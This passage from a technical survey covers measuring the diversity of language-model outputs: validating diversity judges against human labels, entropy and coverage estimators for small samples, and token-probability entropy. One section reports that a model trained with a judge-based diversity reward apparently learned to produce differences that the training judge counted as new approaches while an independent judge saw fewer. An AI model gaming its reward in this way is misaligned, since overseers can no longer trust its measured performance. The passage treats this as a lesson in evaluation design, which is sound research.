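| Sentence embedding distance | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mainly changed the form of the text. The models are old, but the finding still matters for validating diversity measures, because a measure that follows temperature closely may be responding only to wording.

They also released McDiv, a benchmark of 6,000 such sets, including a harder subset of 3,000 selected so that distinct-n cannot identify which sets have varied content. According to *I've Seen How This Goes*, the low-diversity human-written sets in the harder subset are often paraphrases of one dramatic ending, which is less predictable to a language model than ordinary varied endings are. Measures based on a model's probabilities can therefore misjudge these sets for a reason unrelated to diversity.

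In pilot tests, people gave low diversity ratings to sets of poor-quality replies even when the replies differed, so Tevet and Berant had raters judge quality first and then told them to ignore it when rating diversity. They also asked each rater to write a reply before rating, to make sure the rater had read the prompt. They found that sets of more than ten replies were hard to rate, and that rating whole sets was more accurate and cheaper than averaging pairwise ratings. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests the effect of quality as a possible reason why one method's stories did worse, relative to the other methods, in human diversity ratings than in automatic scores.

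Jain and colleagues compared several measures with human judgment on several types of task. Eleven people labeled 105 pairs of replies as the same or different, without being told what kind of difference to look for. The rank correlation with their majority vote was 0.63 for vocabulary, 0.78 for embeddings and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. Three LLM judges, which received a definition of difference for each type of task, had correlations between 0.90 and 0.94. On questions such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country", the classifier's correlation was only 0.13, while all three judges matched the majority on all 15 pairs.

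This is good evidence for giving a judge a task-specific definition, but the study may somewhat overstate how well the judges perform, because some of the pairs came from prompts that asked the model to vary the features listed in those definitions. The judges also did worse on creative writing (0.67 to 0.87), where people agreed with each other least.

### NoveltyBench's models and writers

Zhang and colleagues used their classifier to compare 20 models, all from 2024 or early 2025. The average number of classes in ten replies ranged from 1.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.74 for Llama 3.2 1B. Larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 2, for example, averaged 5.66 classes with 2 billion parameters, 3.25 with 9 billion and 3.03 with 27 billion. One exception was Llama, whose 405-billion-parameter model averaged 3.20 classes, compared with 2.49 for the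 70-billion one.

A high count of classes can include many bad replies. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a utility score, which gives credit only to replies in a new class, weights them by quality and counts later replies less. Llama 3.2 1B produced more classes than Gemma 2 2B but had a lower utility score, 2.81 out of 10 compared with 4.63.

For comparison with people, eight of the researchers each answered 100 of the prompts. Their answers were more diverse than eight samples from each of three large models. When asked to name a Fields Medal winner, the eight people gave seven different names, while four of five printed replies from GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani. All eight people worked or studied at the same institution, so a broader group would probably have given even more varied answers. However, the comparison is between many people and one model, and a single person asked the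 same question eight times might also repeat an answer. The three models roughly matched the eight people when each new request included the earlier answers and asked for a different one.

### Different approaches to a mathematics problem

Jain and colleagues left mathematical problem-solving out of their human study because the participants lacked the background. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied such problem-solving. They count two correct solutions as different approaches if the solutions differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), how they set up the problem, or the viewpoint they take on it.

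Researchers built 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. Half the pairs used the same approach and half used different ones. Two of 17 annotators, all with engineering-related degrees, independently labelled each pair. They agreed on 80% of pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% for algebra but 67% for geometry and for counting and probability, so the definition is much clearer in some areas than in others.

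Their judge, GPT-5.2, matched the final labels on 85% of pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80%. The judge made only 2 errors on the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, but it matched only 6 of the 16 disputed labels, fewer than expected from guessing. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85%, with 7 errors on the agreed pairs and 5 on the disputed ones. The judges are reliable when the difference is clear, but the disputed pairs may have no correct answer.

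With early versions of the instructions, the judge separated solutions that differed only in notation or in an extra verification step. In the final version, Lee and colleagues listed such differences as irrelevant and told the judge to merge groups when in doubt. They wrote this version using separate examples and kept the 80 pairs for the final test.

They then tested five older measures: bigram distance, self-BLEU, embedding distance, the share of different equations, and a score that compares solutions step by step. Each comparison used two sets of four correct solutions. According to the judge, one set contained one more approach than the other, and a measure passed if it gave that set the higher score. In the easiest tier, the sets had one and two approaches. In the harder tiers, they had two and three, or three and four. For solutions from all three models, the older measures did well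 in the easiest tier, but their success rates fell substantially in the harder ones.

Bigram and embedding distance fail to tell approaches apart for two reasons. First, correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions and the format of the answer. The median word overlap was 61.2% by one measure, and both distances performed worse on problems with more overlap. Second, when a model made small changes to wording or notation, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, solutions with the same approach ended up further apart than original solutions with different approaches.

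The harder tiers depend on how the judge groups solutions. Human labels support its decisions about whether two solutions differ, but nobody checked by hand how many approaches a set contained. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be the judge's errors.

Using different approaches to a problem can also improve accuracy. Lee and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model one, two or four plans for solving each problem. In every case, they generated 16 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 58.1% with one plan to 64.9% with four.

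### Training that keeps only the surface diversity

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers tends to reduce diversity, and several training methods add a reward for varied solutions to prevent this. Lee and colleagues tested whether such rewards preserve a variety of approaches. They trained the Qwen2.5 3B base model with a standard method (GRPO), a reward for spread-out embeddings (DQO), and rewards for different wording or different equations (two versions of DIVER). The table shows averages over three training runs, and its last column gives the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions.

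| Training | Accuracy on first attempt | Approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 28.4% | 1.71 |
| DQO | 25.8% | 1.69 |
| DIVER, wording | 28.8% | 1.61 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 1.75 |

All four training methods reduced the variety of approaches relative to the base model, whether GPT or Claude was the judge. The diversity rewards made no clear difference to this loss, since results varied by about 0.1 between runs. DIVER preserved the variety of wording and equations that it rewarded, so someone who tracked only that measure would have missed the loss of approaches. When wording became more varied later in training, 80.6% of the gain came from pairs of solutions with the same approach, which means the model was writing up a smaller set of approaches in more ways.

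One remedy is to reward different approaches directly. Lee and colleagues tried this with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge during training. The judge grouped the correct solutions by approach. Each solution then received a diversity reward of 1/√n, where n was the number of solutions in its group, so solutions with rarer approaches received larger rewards.

Training with the diversity reward reduced the number of approaches more than training without it. GPT-5.2, which took no part in the training, counted 38% fewer approaches afterwards, down from 2.30 to 1.43, compared with 1.79 after plain GRPO. The Qwen judge's count fell by only 18%, from 2.03 to 1.66. GPT-5.2 thus counted more approaches than Qwen before training but fewer afterwards, and two other reward formulas led to the same reversal. Most likely, the model learned to produce differences that the Qwen judge counted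 as new approaches and GPT-5.2 didn't.

Lee and colleagues ran this experiment with only one size of model, so stronger judges might stay more accurate. Still, a judge's agreement with people before training is weak evidence of its accuracy on outputs from a model trained against it. Measuring the diversity of such a model requires a judge that was not used in training, and ideally new human labels on the model's outputs.

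### Choosing a rule and checking it

A good first step is to write down what should count as different, in a sentence that someone else could apply. For metaphors about time, this might be "the thing that time is compared to". The task categories of Jain and colleagues are a useful starting point. The differences that matter are in the solution strategy for a request to design a room, and in the factual perspective for a question about why Isaac Newton is famous. If no one can write such a sentence, it may be more honest to report a distance measure than a count of classes.

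The simplest method that can apply the rule for counting two outputs as different is usually the best. For short answers, such as countries or dice rolls, a program can extract the answers and compare them as strings. Distinct-n is enough if the question is about wording. Embeddings are useful for comparing many sets of outputs quickly. Plots, arguments and solution strategies generally need a judge with a written definition of "different".

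The next step is to label some pairs by hand. The pairs should come from the actual prompts and from every policy in the comparison, and the labellers shouldn't know which policy produced each output. Two people should label each pair, because if they often disagree, the rule is unclear and needs rewriting before anyone can assess the judge.

A hundred labelled pairs give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a method gets 79 of them right, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 86%. Overall accuracy can also mislead when most pairs are alike, because if 90% of a policy's pairs express the same idea, a method that labels every pair "same" is 90% accurate. It is better to report two error rates, one for different outputs that the method merges and one for equivalent outputs that it splits. If these rates differ between two policies, some of the apparent difference in diversity may come from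 the method. Labelling a few complete sets as well shows how pairwise errors affect the final count.

Whether splitting one idea into two classes is worse than merging two ideas into one depends on the claim. Splitting can make a certified lower bound on the number of classes false, while merging only makes the bound weaker. A judge that merges doubtful cases, like the one Lee and colleagues used, is therefore better for showing that a policy is diverse, and one that splits them is better for showing that a policy has collapsed. A person can also easily check a lower bound by reading just one output from each class and confirming that they all differ.

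## Estimating diversity from a limited number of samples

Suppose that ten replies to the prompt about time compare it to a river five times, to a thief twice, and to a weaver, a candle and a train once each. The class counts are 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The simplest way to estimate the policy's entropy is to treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities:

Ĥ = −Σ (cᵢ/n) ln(cᵢ/n)

Here cᵢ is the count of class i and n is the number of samples. Statisticians call this the *plug-in estimate*, and language model researchers usually call it *discrete semantic entropy*. For the ten replies it gives 1.36 nats, an effective number of 3.9. That is probably too low, but the size of the error depends on classes missing from the sample. Some corrections put the effective number above 12.

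### Why observed frequencies understate entropy

Sampling noise tends to make observed frequencies more uneven than the true probabilities. For example, a policy that gives each of two answers half the time has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Two samples from it agree half the time, which gives an entropy estimate of zero, and differ half the time, which gives 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value.

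Over repeated samples, the average entropy computed from observed frequencies is never higher than the true entropy. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so by Jensen's inequality this average is at most the entropy of the average frequencies, which equal the true probabilities. A single estimate can still be too high by chance.

The bias is worst when the samples miss some classes entirely. Like the Vendi Score, the plug-in effective number can't exceed the number of samples. Samples can easily miss a class even when there are only a few. If five classes have probabilities in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, the rarest has a probability of 8.8%, and ten samples will all miss it 40% of the time.

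The Miller–Madow correction adds (k − 1)/(2n) to the plug-in estimate, where k is the number of classes seen. For the ten replies, this adds 0.2 nats and raises the effective number to 4.8. Hashino and Tsukuda (2026), in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman-Yor Process*, note that this correction tends to do poorly when the sample is small relative to the true number of classes. The formula counts only the classes seen, so it doesn't account for how much the sample missed.

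### Good–Turing coverage

Alan Turing's estimate of the missing mass, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once and n is the number of samples. The estimated coverage is 1 − f₁/n. The weaver, the candle and the train each appeared once in the ten samples, so the estimated missing mass is 0.3 and the estimated coverage is 0.7.

This works because each reply is a fresh draw relative to the other nine, so the chance that its class is absent from them is the expected missing mass after nine samples. The estimate is the fraction of replies whose class is absent from the other nine, here three out of ten, and on average it equals that mass exactly. The tenth sample can only reduce the missing mass, which means the estimate is slightly too high on average for ten samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) cites a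 proof that the average excess is at most 1/n.

The random error is a bigger problem. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate can reach about 0.61/n for the least favorable distributions. This gives a typical error of 0.25 with ten samples, so if the estimated coverage is 0.7, the true coverage might be 0.5 or 0.9. With 100 samples, the typical error is 0.08. A better formula can't help much, because no estimator can guarantee a mean squared error below about 0.25/n, or a typical error of 0.16 with ten samples.

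A small absolute error can also be a large relative error. If every class appears at least twice, the estimated missing mass is zero, although the true value might be a thousandth or a millionth. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator achieves a small relative error for every distribution, even with unlimited samples. Very rare outputs need different methods, which a later section describes.

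The same idea works without meaning classes. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) replaces "same class" with "within distance r", so the share of samples with no neighbor within r estimates the probability that a new output will be at least that far from everything seen. This suits outputs that have an embedding but no clear boundary between ideas. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studies a related quantity, the probability that a new draw is close to some value seen exactly k times, and proves that overlapping neighborhoods don't worsen the order of the worst-case error. The proof assumes the neighborhoods were fixed before sampling. Its guarantee is loose for small samples, and even with 1,000 samples and k = 1 it allows a typical error of about 0.15.

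### The Chao–Shen estimator

The Chao–Shen estimator uses coverage to correct the entropy in two steps. It first multiplies each observed frequency by the coverage, which leaves 30% of the probability for unseen classes. It then divides each class's contribution by the chance that a class of that probability appears in the sample at all:

Ĥ = −Σ p̃ᵢ ln p̃ᵢ / [1 − (1 − p̃ᵢ)ⁿ], where p̃ᵢ = (1 − f₁/n) × cᵢ/n

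| Class | Count | Adjusted probability | Chance of appearing in ten samples | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 5 | 35% | 98.7% | 0.372 |
| Thief | 2 | 14% | 77.9% | 0.353 |
| Weaver | 1 | 7% | 51.6% | 0.361 |
| Candle | 1 | 7% | 51.6% | 0.361 |
| Train | 1 | 7% | 51.6% | 0.361 |

The total entropy estimate is 1.81 nats, which corresponds to an effective number of 6.1 classes. A class with a probability of 7% appears in only about half of samples of this size, so each of the three classes seen once is counted roughly twice, once for itself and once for a similar class that the sample missed. These three classes contribute 60% of the entropy estimate.

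This treats the unseen classes as about as common as the rarest ones in the sample, but they may be much rarer. For example, a policy might give the river 50% of the time, the thief 20%, and each of 1,000 other metaphors 0.03%. Its effective number is 22. It has an 8.5% chance of giving five rivers, two thieves and three different other metaphors. A policy whose true probabilities equal the observed frequencies has only a 1.9% chance of giving the observed counts. So the sample fits the long-tailed policy better than the one the plug-in estimate assumes.

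The Chao–Shen estimator also fails when every reply belongs to a different class, because the estimated coverage is then zero and so are all the adjusted probabilities.

### The hybrid estimator and its test

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a hybrid that avoids this failure. They combine two estimates of the total number of classes. One divides the number of classes seen by the coverage, which gives 5/0.7 = 7.1 for the ten replies. The other comes from the entailment classifier's probabilities, before anyone rounds them to "same" or "different". It treats the replies as points in a network, with stronger links between replies that more probably entail each other, and calculates

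U = Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the network's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes its links. If the classifier is certain about every pair, U is simply the number of separate groups. Uncertain pairs give it a fractional value.

The hybrid takes the larger of the two estimates, or U alone if every class appeared once. It divides the number of classes seen by this estimate to get the coverage for the Chao–Shen formula. If the classifier is certain about the ten replies, U is 5, the larger estimate is 7.1, and the effective number stays at 6.1. A U of 10 would raise the effective number only to 6.3.

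The first estimate of the total, 7.1, is probably too low. It divides the number of classes seen by the Good–Turing coverage, which treats coverage as the share of classes seen, but coverage is the share of the probability that those classes hold. The two shares are equal only if the unseen classes are as common on average as the seen ones, and they are usually rarer.

McCabe and colleagues tested the plug-in, Chao–Shen and hybrid estimators on five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They used four question sets and drew ten replies to each question at temperature 1, without truncation. The true entropy is unknown, so they compared each estimate with one from 100 samples. The table shows each estimator's mean squared error, averaged here over the five models.

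| Question set | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO (several correct answers) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for all 20 pairs of model and question set, but its errors are still large. A mean squared error of 0.77 means a typical error of 0.88 nats, or a factor of 2.4 in the effective number.

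The standard of comparison is itself a plug-in estimate. It weights the classes by the probabilities of the sampled texts instead of counting them, but it gives no probability to classes missing from the 100 samples, so it is also biased low. For a policy that gives one answer half the time and spreads the other half evenly over 1,000 answers, the true effective number is 63, and 100 samples give a plug-in estimate of about 14. An estimator that correctly returned 63 from ten samples would be given a squared error of about 2.3, worse than any average in the table.

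McCabe and colleagues defend the 100-sample standard by showing that each further batch of ten samples adds less information about the class distribution, and that the gain levels off well before 100. But the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data, so it can't change the observed frequencies much even if it consists entirely of new classes. The standard is more convincing for factual questions with a few likely answers than for stories or metaphors. The test is good evidence that the hybrid predicts the 100-sample estimate, which is useful in itself, but weaker evidence that it predicts the true entropy.

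Coverage corrections can also overshoot. For three POTATO questions, one model gave only two classes in 100 samples, and both happened to appear in the first ten. The hybrid's estimates were about ten times the 100-sample values, because a rare class that appears in ten samples looks more common than it is. For example, with counts of 9 and 1, Chao–Shen gives an effective number of 1.7, but the true value is 1.06 if the second answer has a probability of 1%.

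### Assumptions about unseen classes

A Bayesian estimator states its assumption about unseen classes openly. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, begin with K possible classes and a Dirichlet distribution, which expresses a belief about their probabilities before any sampling. They update this belief with the counts and take the average entropy under it:

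E[H] = ψ(n + Kα + 1) − Σ [(cⱼ + α)/(n + Kα)] ψ(cⱼ + α + 1)

The sum covers all K classes, including those with a count of zero. The digamma function ψ behaves much like a logarithm. The parameter α controls how even the probabilities are likely to be. With α = 1, the ten replies give an effective number of 3.9 if K is 5, 6.6 if K is 10 and 12.4 if K is 20.

K is unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues learn how often each value of K occurs from a separate set of prompts. For a new prompt, they rule out values smaller than the number of classes already seen and average over the rest. If only 5 and 10 were left, with equal weight, the ten replies would give an effective number of 5.1. The weights don't take into account how likely the observed counts are under each remaining value of K. With α = 1, counts of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 in any order are 2.7 times as likely with ten classes as with five.

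Ciosek and colleagues also use the probability that the model assigns to each sampled text. The probability of a class must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct texts sampled from it, which rules out many distributions when answers are short. This constraint would be almost useless for stories, since any particular story has a tiny probability. Their method can also stop sampling once the uncertainty about the entropy is low enough, which leaves more samples for harder prompts.

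The estimator was tested on three models and four question sets by measuring how well its entropy estimates separated wrong answers from right ones. It matched the standard method's performance with 59% as many samples. This reduction is useful for detecting errors, but the test depends only on how the estimates rank the answers. Doubling every estimate would give the same performance, so the result shows little about how accurate the estimates are in nats.

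Hashino and Tsukuda set no limit on the number of classes. They use a Pitman–Yor process, which spreads the leftover probability over infinitely many, increasingly rare classes, and choose its parameters using the Good–Turing estimate. In simulations with 5,000 classes, their estimator had the lowest error of the methods tested on very small samples for all five kinds of distribution, but it lost accuracy at moderate sample sizes. All the simulations had this many classes, which favors estimators that assume a long tail. A policy with only five classes would be a harder test.

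The table shows how much these assumptions matter for the same ten replies.

| Method | Entropy (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.36 | 3.9 |
| Miller–Madow | 1.56 | 4.8 |
| Chao–Shen | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| Bayesian, 5 classes | 1.37 | 3.9 |
| Bayesian, 10 classes | 1.89 | 6.6 |
| Bayesian, 20 classes | 2.52 | 12.4 |
| Pitman–Yor | 2.32 | 10.2 |

At a coverage of 0.7, the choice of formula affects the estimate more than most differences between models would. Drawing more samples is better than looking for the perfect correction. When more sampling isn't possible, reporting the plug-in estimate, the Chao–Shen estimate and the coverage together at least lets readers see how much of the result is extrapolation.

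### Comparing two policies at equal coverage

When two policies have samples of different sizes, the larger sample tends to look more diverse. *Rarefaction* corrects for this by averaging the measured diversity over random subsamples of a common size. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that word entropy in text from populations of AI agents depended on the amount of text. Rarefying to the same number of tokens greatly weakened this dependence but didn't remove it, and the remaining dependence varied with the number of tokens chosen.

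Equal sample sizes can still be unfair, because the same number of draws captures less of a more diverse policy. *Coverage-based rarefaction* makes the samples equally complete instead. For a subsample of m replies out of n, the estimated coverage is

Ĉ(m) = 1 − Σ (cᵢ/n) × C(n − cᵢ, m) / C(n − 1, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The investigator finds the policy with the lowest coverage and reduces the other samples until they match it. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses this method to compare 27 models by effective number.

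Suppose a second policy gives counts of 6, 2 and 2. The formula gives a coverage of 0.70 for nine replies from the first policy but for only three from the second. The effective numbers below come from the average plug-in entropy of the subsamples.

| Comparison | First policy | Second policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes, ten replies each | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Classes, coverage 0.70 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
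| Effective number, ten replies each | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Effective number, coverage 0.70 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

At equal sample sizes, the second policy's sample is nearly complete, which makes the two policies look more alike. The values at equal coverage are useful only for comparison, because they are lower than the original estimates, which were probably already too low. The comparison also leaves out the remaining 30% of the probability, where the ranking could reverse, and the coverage estimates are very rough with samples this small.

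### How many theorems a model knows

Some studies try to estimate richness by predicting how many new classes further sampling would find. If the investigator draws t times as many samples again, the classic prediction is

new classes = t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − t⁴ f₄ + …

where f_s is the number of classes seen exactly s times. For the ten replies, f₁ = 3, f₂ = 1 and f₅ = 1, so ten more replies should contain 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 new classes. For 20 more replies, the prediction is 6 − 4 + 32 = 34 new classes, which is impossible. The powers of t make the formula useless for t much above 1.

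The *smoothed Good–Turing estimator* controls this by multiplying the term for f_s by the probability that a binomial variable with k trials and success probability 1/(t + 1) is at least s. With k = 6, it predicts 3.4 new classes in the next 20 replies.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used this estimator to estimate how many theorems nine models can name. They prompted each model 30,000 times at temperature 1, requesting 20 theorems each time. They kept the names they could find on Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki, and merged names that led to the same page. Then they predicted how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers. Their strict count includes only names with the word "theorem", and their broad count adds lemmas, laws, formulas and other terms.

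| Model | Strict count, seen | Strict count, estimated total | Broad count, seen | Broad count, estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,289 | 2,645 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 1,266 | 1,703 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 974 | 2,410 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 663 | 1,385 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 162 | 203 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but the estimated total is higher for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues consider this plausible because GPT-4o had more training data.

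The estimator was checked by hiding part of the data and predicting how many theorems appeared only there. The predictions were close to the true numbers when the hidden part was one, two or three times the size of the visible part. This is good evidence that the estimator works for short extrapolations, but the totals in the table extrapolate by a factor of 100, to about 60 million further answers, and the estimator has not been tested over that range.

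Some of the estimates contradict each other. DeepSeek-V3 has an estimated total of 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical results of all kinds, which include theorems. In a similar experiment, Mistral 7B has an estimated total of 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 human diseases overall.

Li and colleagues chose t = 100 partly because the estimates stop growing much at around t = 80. The formula itself causes this plateau. As t grows with k fixed, the weight on each f_s approaches a constant. For k = 6, these constants are 6 for f₁, −15 for f₂ and 20 for f₃. The estimate would therefore level off even for a policy with endless new answers.

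For small samples, the estimate can depend heavily on k. With t = 100, the estimated number of unseen classes for the ten metaphors is 9 for k = 6, 49 for k = 8 and 217 for k = 10. Li and colleagues chose k by testing these three values on held-out data, and report that their totals were not very sensitive to it. This is believable because their samples were far larger, but the method isn't suitable for ten replies.

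The 20 theorems in one answer are also not independent draws. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) adapts the Good-Turing estimator to draws that each contain several items, so the whole answer counts as one draw. Its confidence interval depends only on the total number of items seen, how many were seen once and how many were seen twice.

Li and colleagues applied the same estimator to open-ended prompts, collecting 1,000 separate replies per model and grouping them into classes by embedding distance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 696 different answers when asked for a possible application of language models, out of an estimated 3,013, and 133 when asked for a dream job, out of an estimated 543. For most models, the sample contained about 23% of the estimated total on both prompts. Li and colleagues interpret this as a common tendency of language models to express only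 a small part of what they could produce. This pattern may also come partly from the estimator, which applies nearly the same weights to every sample.

### What samples can certify

If the ten metaphors are sorted into classes correctly, the policy's richness is at least 5. This lower bound requires neither a model of the tail nor independent draws.

If the draws are independent, they also give a certified lower bound on the effective number. No class appeared more than five times. A class with a probability above 77.8% would appear five times or fewer in less than 5% of samples, so with 95% confidence no class is that common. The least diverse policy within this limit gives one answer 77.8% of the time and a second answer otherwise. Its entropy is 0.53 nats, so the effective number is at least 1.7. This bound is cautious because it uses only the largest count, and it is far below every estimate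 in the table of methods.

An absent class gives an upper bound on its own probability. With 95% confidence, the limit is the probability that would give the class a 95% chance of appearing in n independent draws:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n for large n. If nobody compares time to a candle in 100 replies, the candle's probability is below 3% with 95% confidence. Getting the limit below one in a million would take about three million replies.

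The investigator has to name the class before looking at the sample. The investigator can also name a list of classes, and if none of them appears, the 3% limit applies to all of them combined. But if the investigator starts with 20 classes and then reports a separate limit for each absent one, each limit should rise to about 5.8% so that all of them hold at once with 95% confidence.

Samples can also bound the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues restate a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the true missing mass differs from f₁/n by no more than

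1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

At 95% confidence this is 0.16 for 1,000 samples and 0.52 for 100. For ten samples it is 1.7, which is useless for a quantity that can't exceed 1.

Drawing new replies gives a much tighter bound. After the first ten replies, the total probability of all classes other than the five seen is fixed, and each new reply has that probability of falling outside the five. If 24 of 100 new replies do, a binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that the classes missing from the first ten replies have a total probability of at most about 32%.

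No such bound exists for richness. Suppose a method uses n samples to compute an upper limit on the number of classes, and the limit is correct at least 95% of the time for every policy. If the method always returns a finite limit, then for a policy P that always compares time to a river, there is some number B that the limit exceeds at most 5% of the time.

A second policy, P′, behaves like P with probability 99.9% and otherwise picks one of M new metaphors at random, where M is larger than B. A sample of 100 replies from P′ contains only rivers 90.5% of the time, and the method can't distinguish such a sample from one drawn from P. Overall, it therefore returns a limit of B or less at least 86% of the time. That limit is wrong because P′ can produce more than B metaphors, so the method doesn't meet its 95% guarantee.

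Making the new metaphors even rarer strengthens the result. A valid method must return "no limit" at least 95% of the time, even for a policy that always gives the same answer. A larger sample doesn't help, because the new metaphors can always be too rare to show up in it.

An upper limit on richness therefore needs an assumption from outside the sample. If every class has a probability of at least 1%, there can't be more than 100 classes, and 757 samples will include all of them with at least 95% confidence. Such an assumption is hard to defend for language models because without truncation, almost any text has some probability. Limiting the length of replies makes the number of possible texts finite, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of up to 100 tokens, that number is about 10⁵⁰⁰.

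## Measuring entropy from token probabilities

Token probabilities give a text's probability from a single sample, which removes the limit on lower bounds obtained by counting repeats. With 1,000 samples, those bounds could not exceed 17.5 nats. Suppose the likeliest of 50 independent replies has a negative log probability of 100 nats. With 95% confidence, at least 94% of the policy's replies are no likelier than that one, since otherwise a likelier reply would probably have turned up among the 50. Entropy is the average negative log probability. These replies contribute at least 0.94 × 100 = 94 nats to that average and the rest cannot lower it, so the entropy over texts is at least 94 nats, with the same confidence.

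The probabilities have to come from the same policy that produced the replies. In the earlier example with four possible next words, top-p truncation at 0.9 lowers the entropy from 0.69 nats to 0.39. Sampling with truncation but averaging the untruncated negative log probabilities gives 0.47, which isn't the entropy of either policy.

### Two estimators of the same entropy

Entropy is the average of −ln π(y | x), so the simplest estimator draws M replies and averages their negative log probabilities:

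L = −(1/M) Σᵢ ln π(yᵢ | x)

The log probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens. Once the earlier tokens are fixed, the average of the term at position t, over everything that could come next, is the entropy of the next-token distribution:

hₜ = −Σ π(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ln π(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all tokens v. An investigator can therefore replace each token's own term with this average, add up the entropies along each reply, and average over replies:

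S = (1/M) Σᵢ Σₜ hₜ(yᵢ)

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that each averages to the true entropy over many repetitions, but they differ in how much they vary from one sample to the next. As an example, two invented policies complete "Time is a" with an adjective and a noun. Policy A picks "slow" 90% of the time and "quick" 10%, then "river" 90% of the time and "thief" 10%, whatever the adjective. Policy B picks "slow" 75% of the time and follows it with "river", "tide" or "glacier", each equally often. The other 25% of the time, it writes "quick thief".

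| Policy | True entropy (nats) | Standard deviation of L, one reply | Standard deviation of S, one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0 |
| B | 1.39 | 0 | 0.48 |

Under policy A, every path passes through the same two next-token entropies, so S is exact after a single reply, while L ranges from 0.21 for "slow river" to 4.61 for "quick thief". Under policy B, all four phrases have a probability of 25%, so L is always ln 4, while S is 1.66 after "slow" and 0.56 after "quick". Summing exact entropies removes the variation from sampling each token but keeps the variation from which path the reply takes. In L, these two sources of variation can cancel out, as they do under policy B. Averaging over 50 replies reduces the standard deviation of L under policy A from 0.93 to 0.13, and that of S under policy B from 0.48 to 0.07.

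L needs one probability per token. S needs a sum over the whole vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory for long replies, and it can't be computed if a provider returns only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. When the full distributions are available, it makes sense to compute both estimates from the same replies and compare their spread. Replacing a sampled term with its exact average, as S does, also reduces the noise in estimates of KL divergence.

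### The branching factor

The entropy of a text grows with its length, which makes totals hard to compare across tasks. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, divide the entropy by the number of tokens N and take the exponential:

B = exp(H/N)

The *branching factor* is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same entropy as the model's output if every step offered the same number of choices.

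They compared base and post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 8, 13 or 70 billion parameters. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, writing news articles and stories, writing about a topic without using banned words, and continuing random strings. For each prompt they drew 50 samples at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. They summed exact next-token entropies for short outputs and used log probabilities for long ones. The per-token error from using log probabilities shrinks towards zero as outputs get longer, and in their data it was small after about 20 tokens.

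Post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. The gap was sometimes much larger at the beginning of the output, with about 12 effective choices for a base model and 1.2 for its post-trained version. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did. More information tended to lower the branching factor for news articles, but a longer list of banned words raised it.

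Some of the two- to fivefold gap may come from the chat template, which only the post-trained models received. Yun and colleagues found that the template by itself can reduce diversity a good deal. The gap also depends on the sampling settings. On science questions at temperature 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the Llama 3 70B base model and 1.28 for the post-trained one.

### Why small samples often look too low

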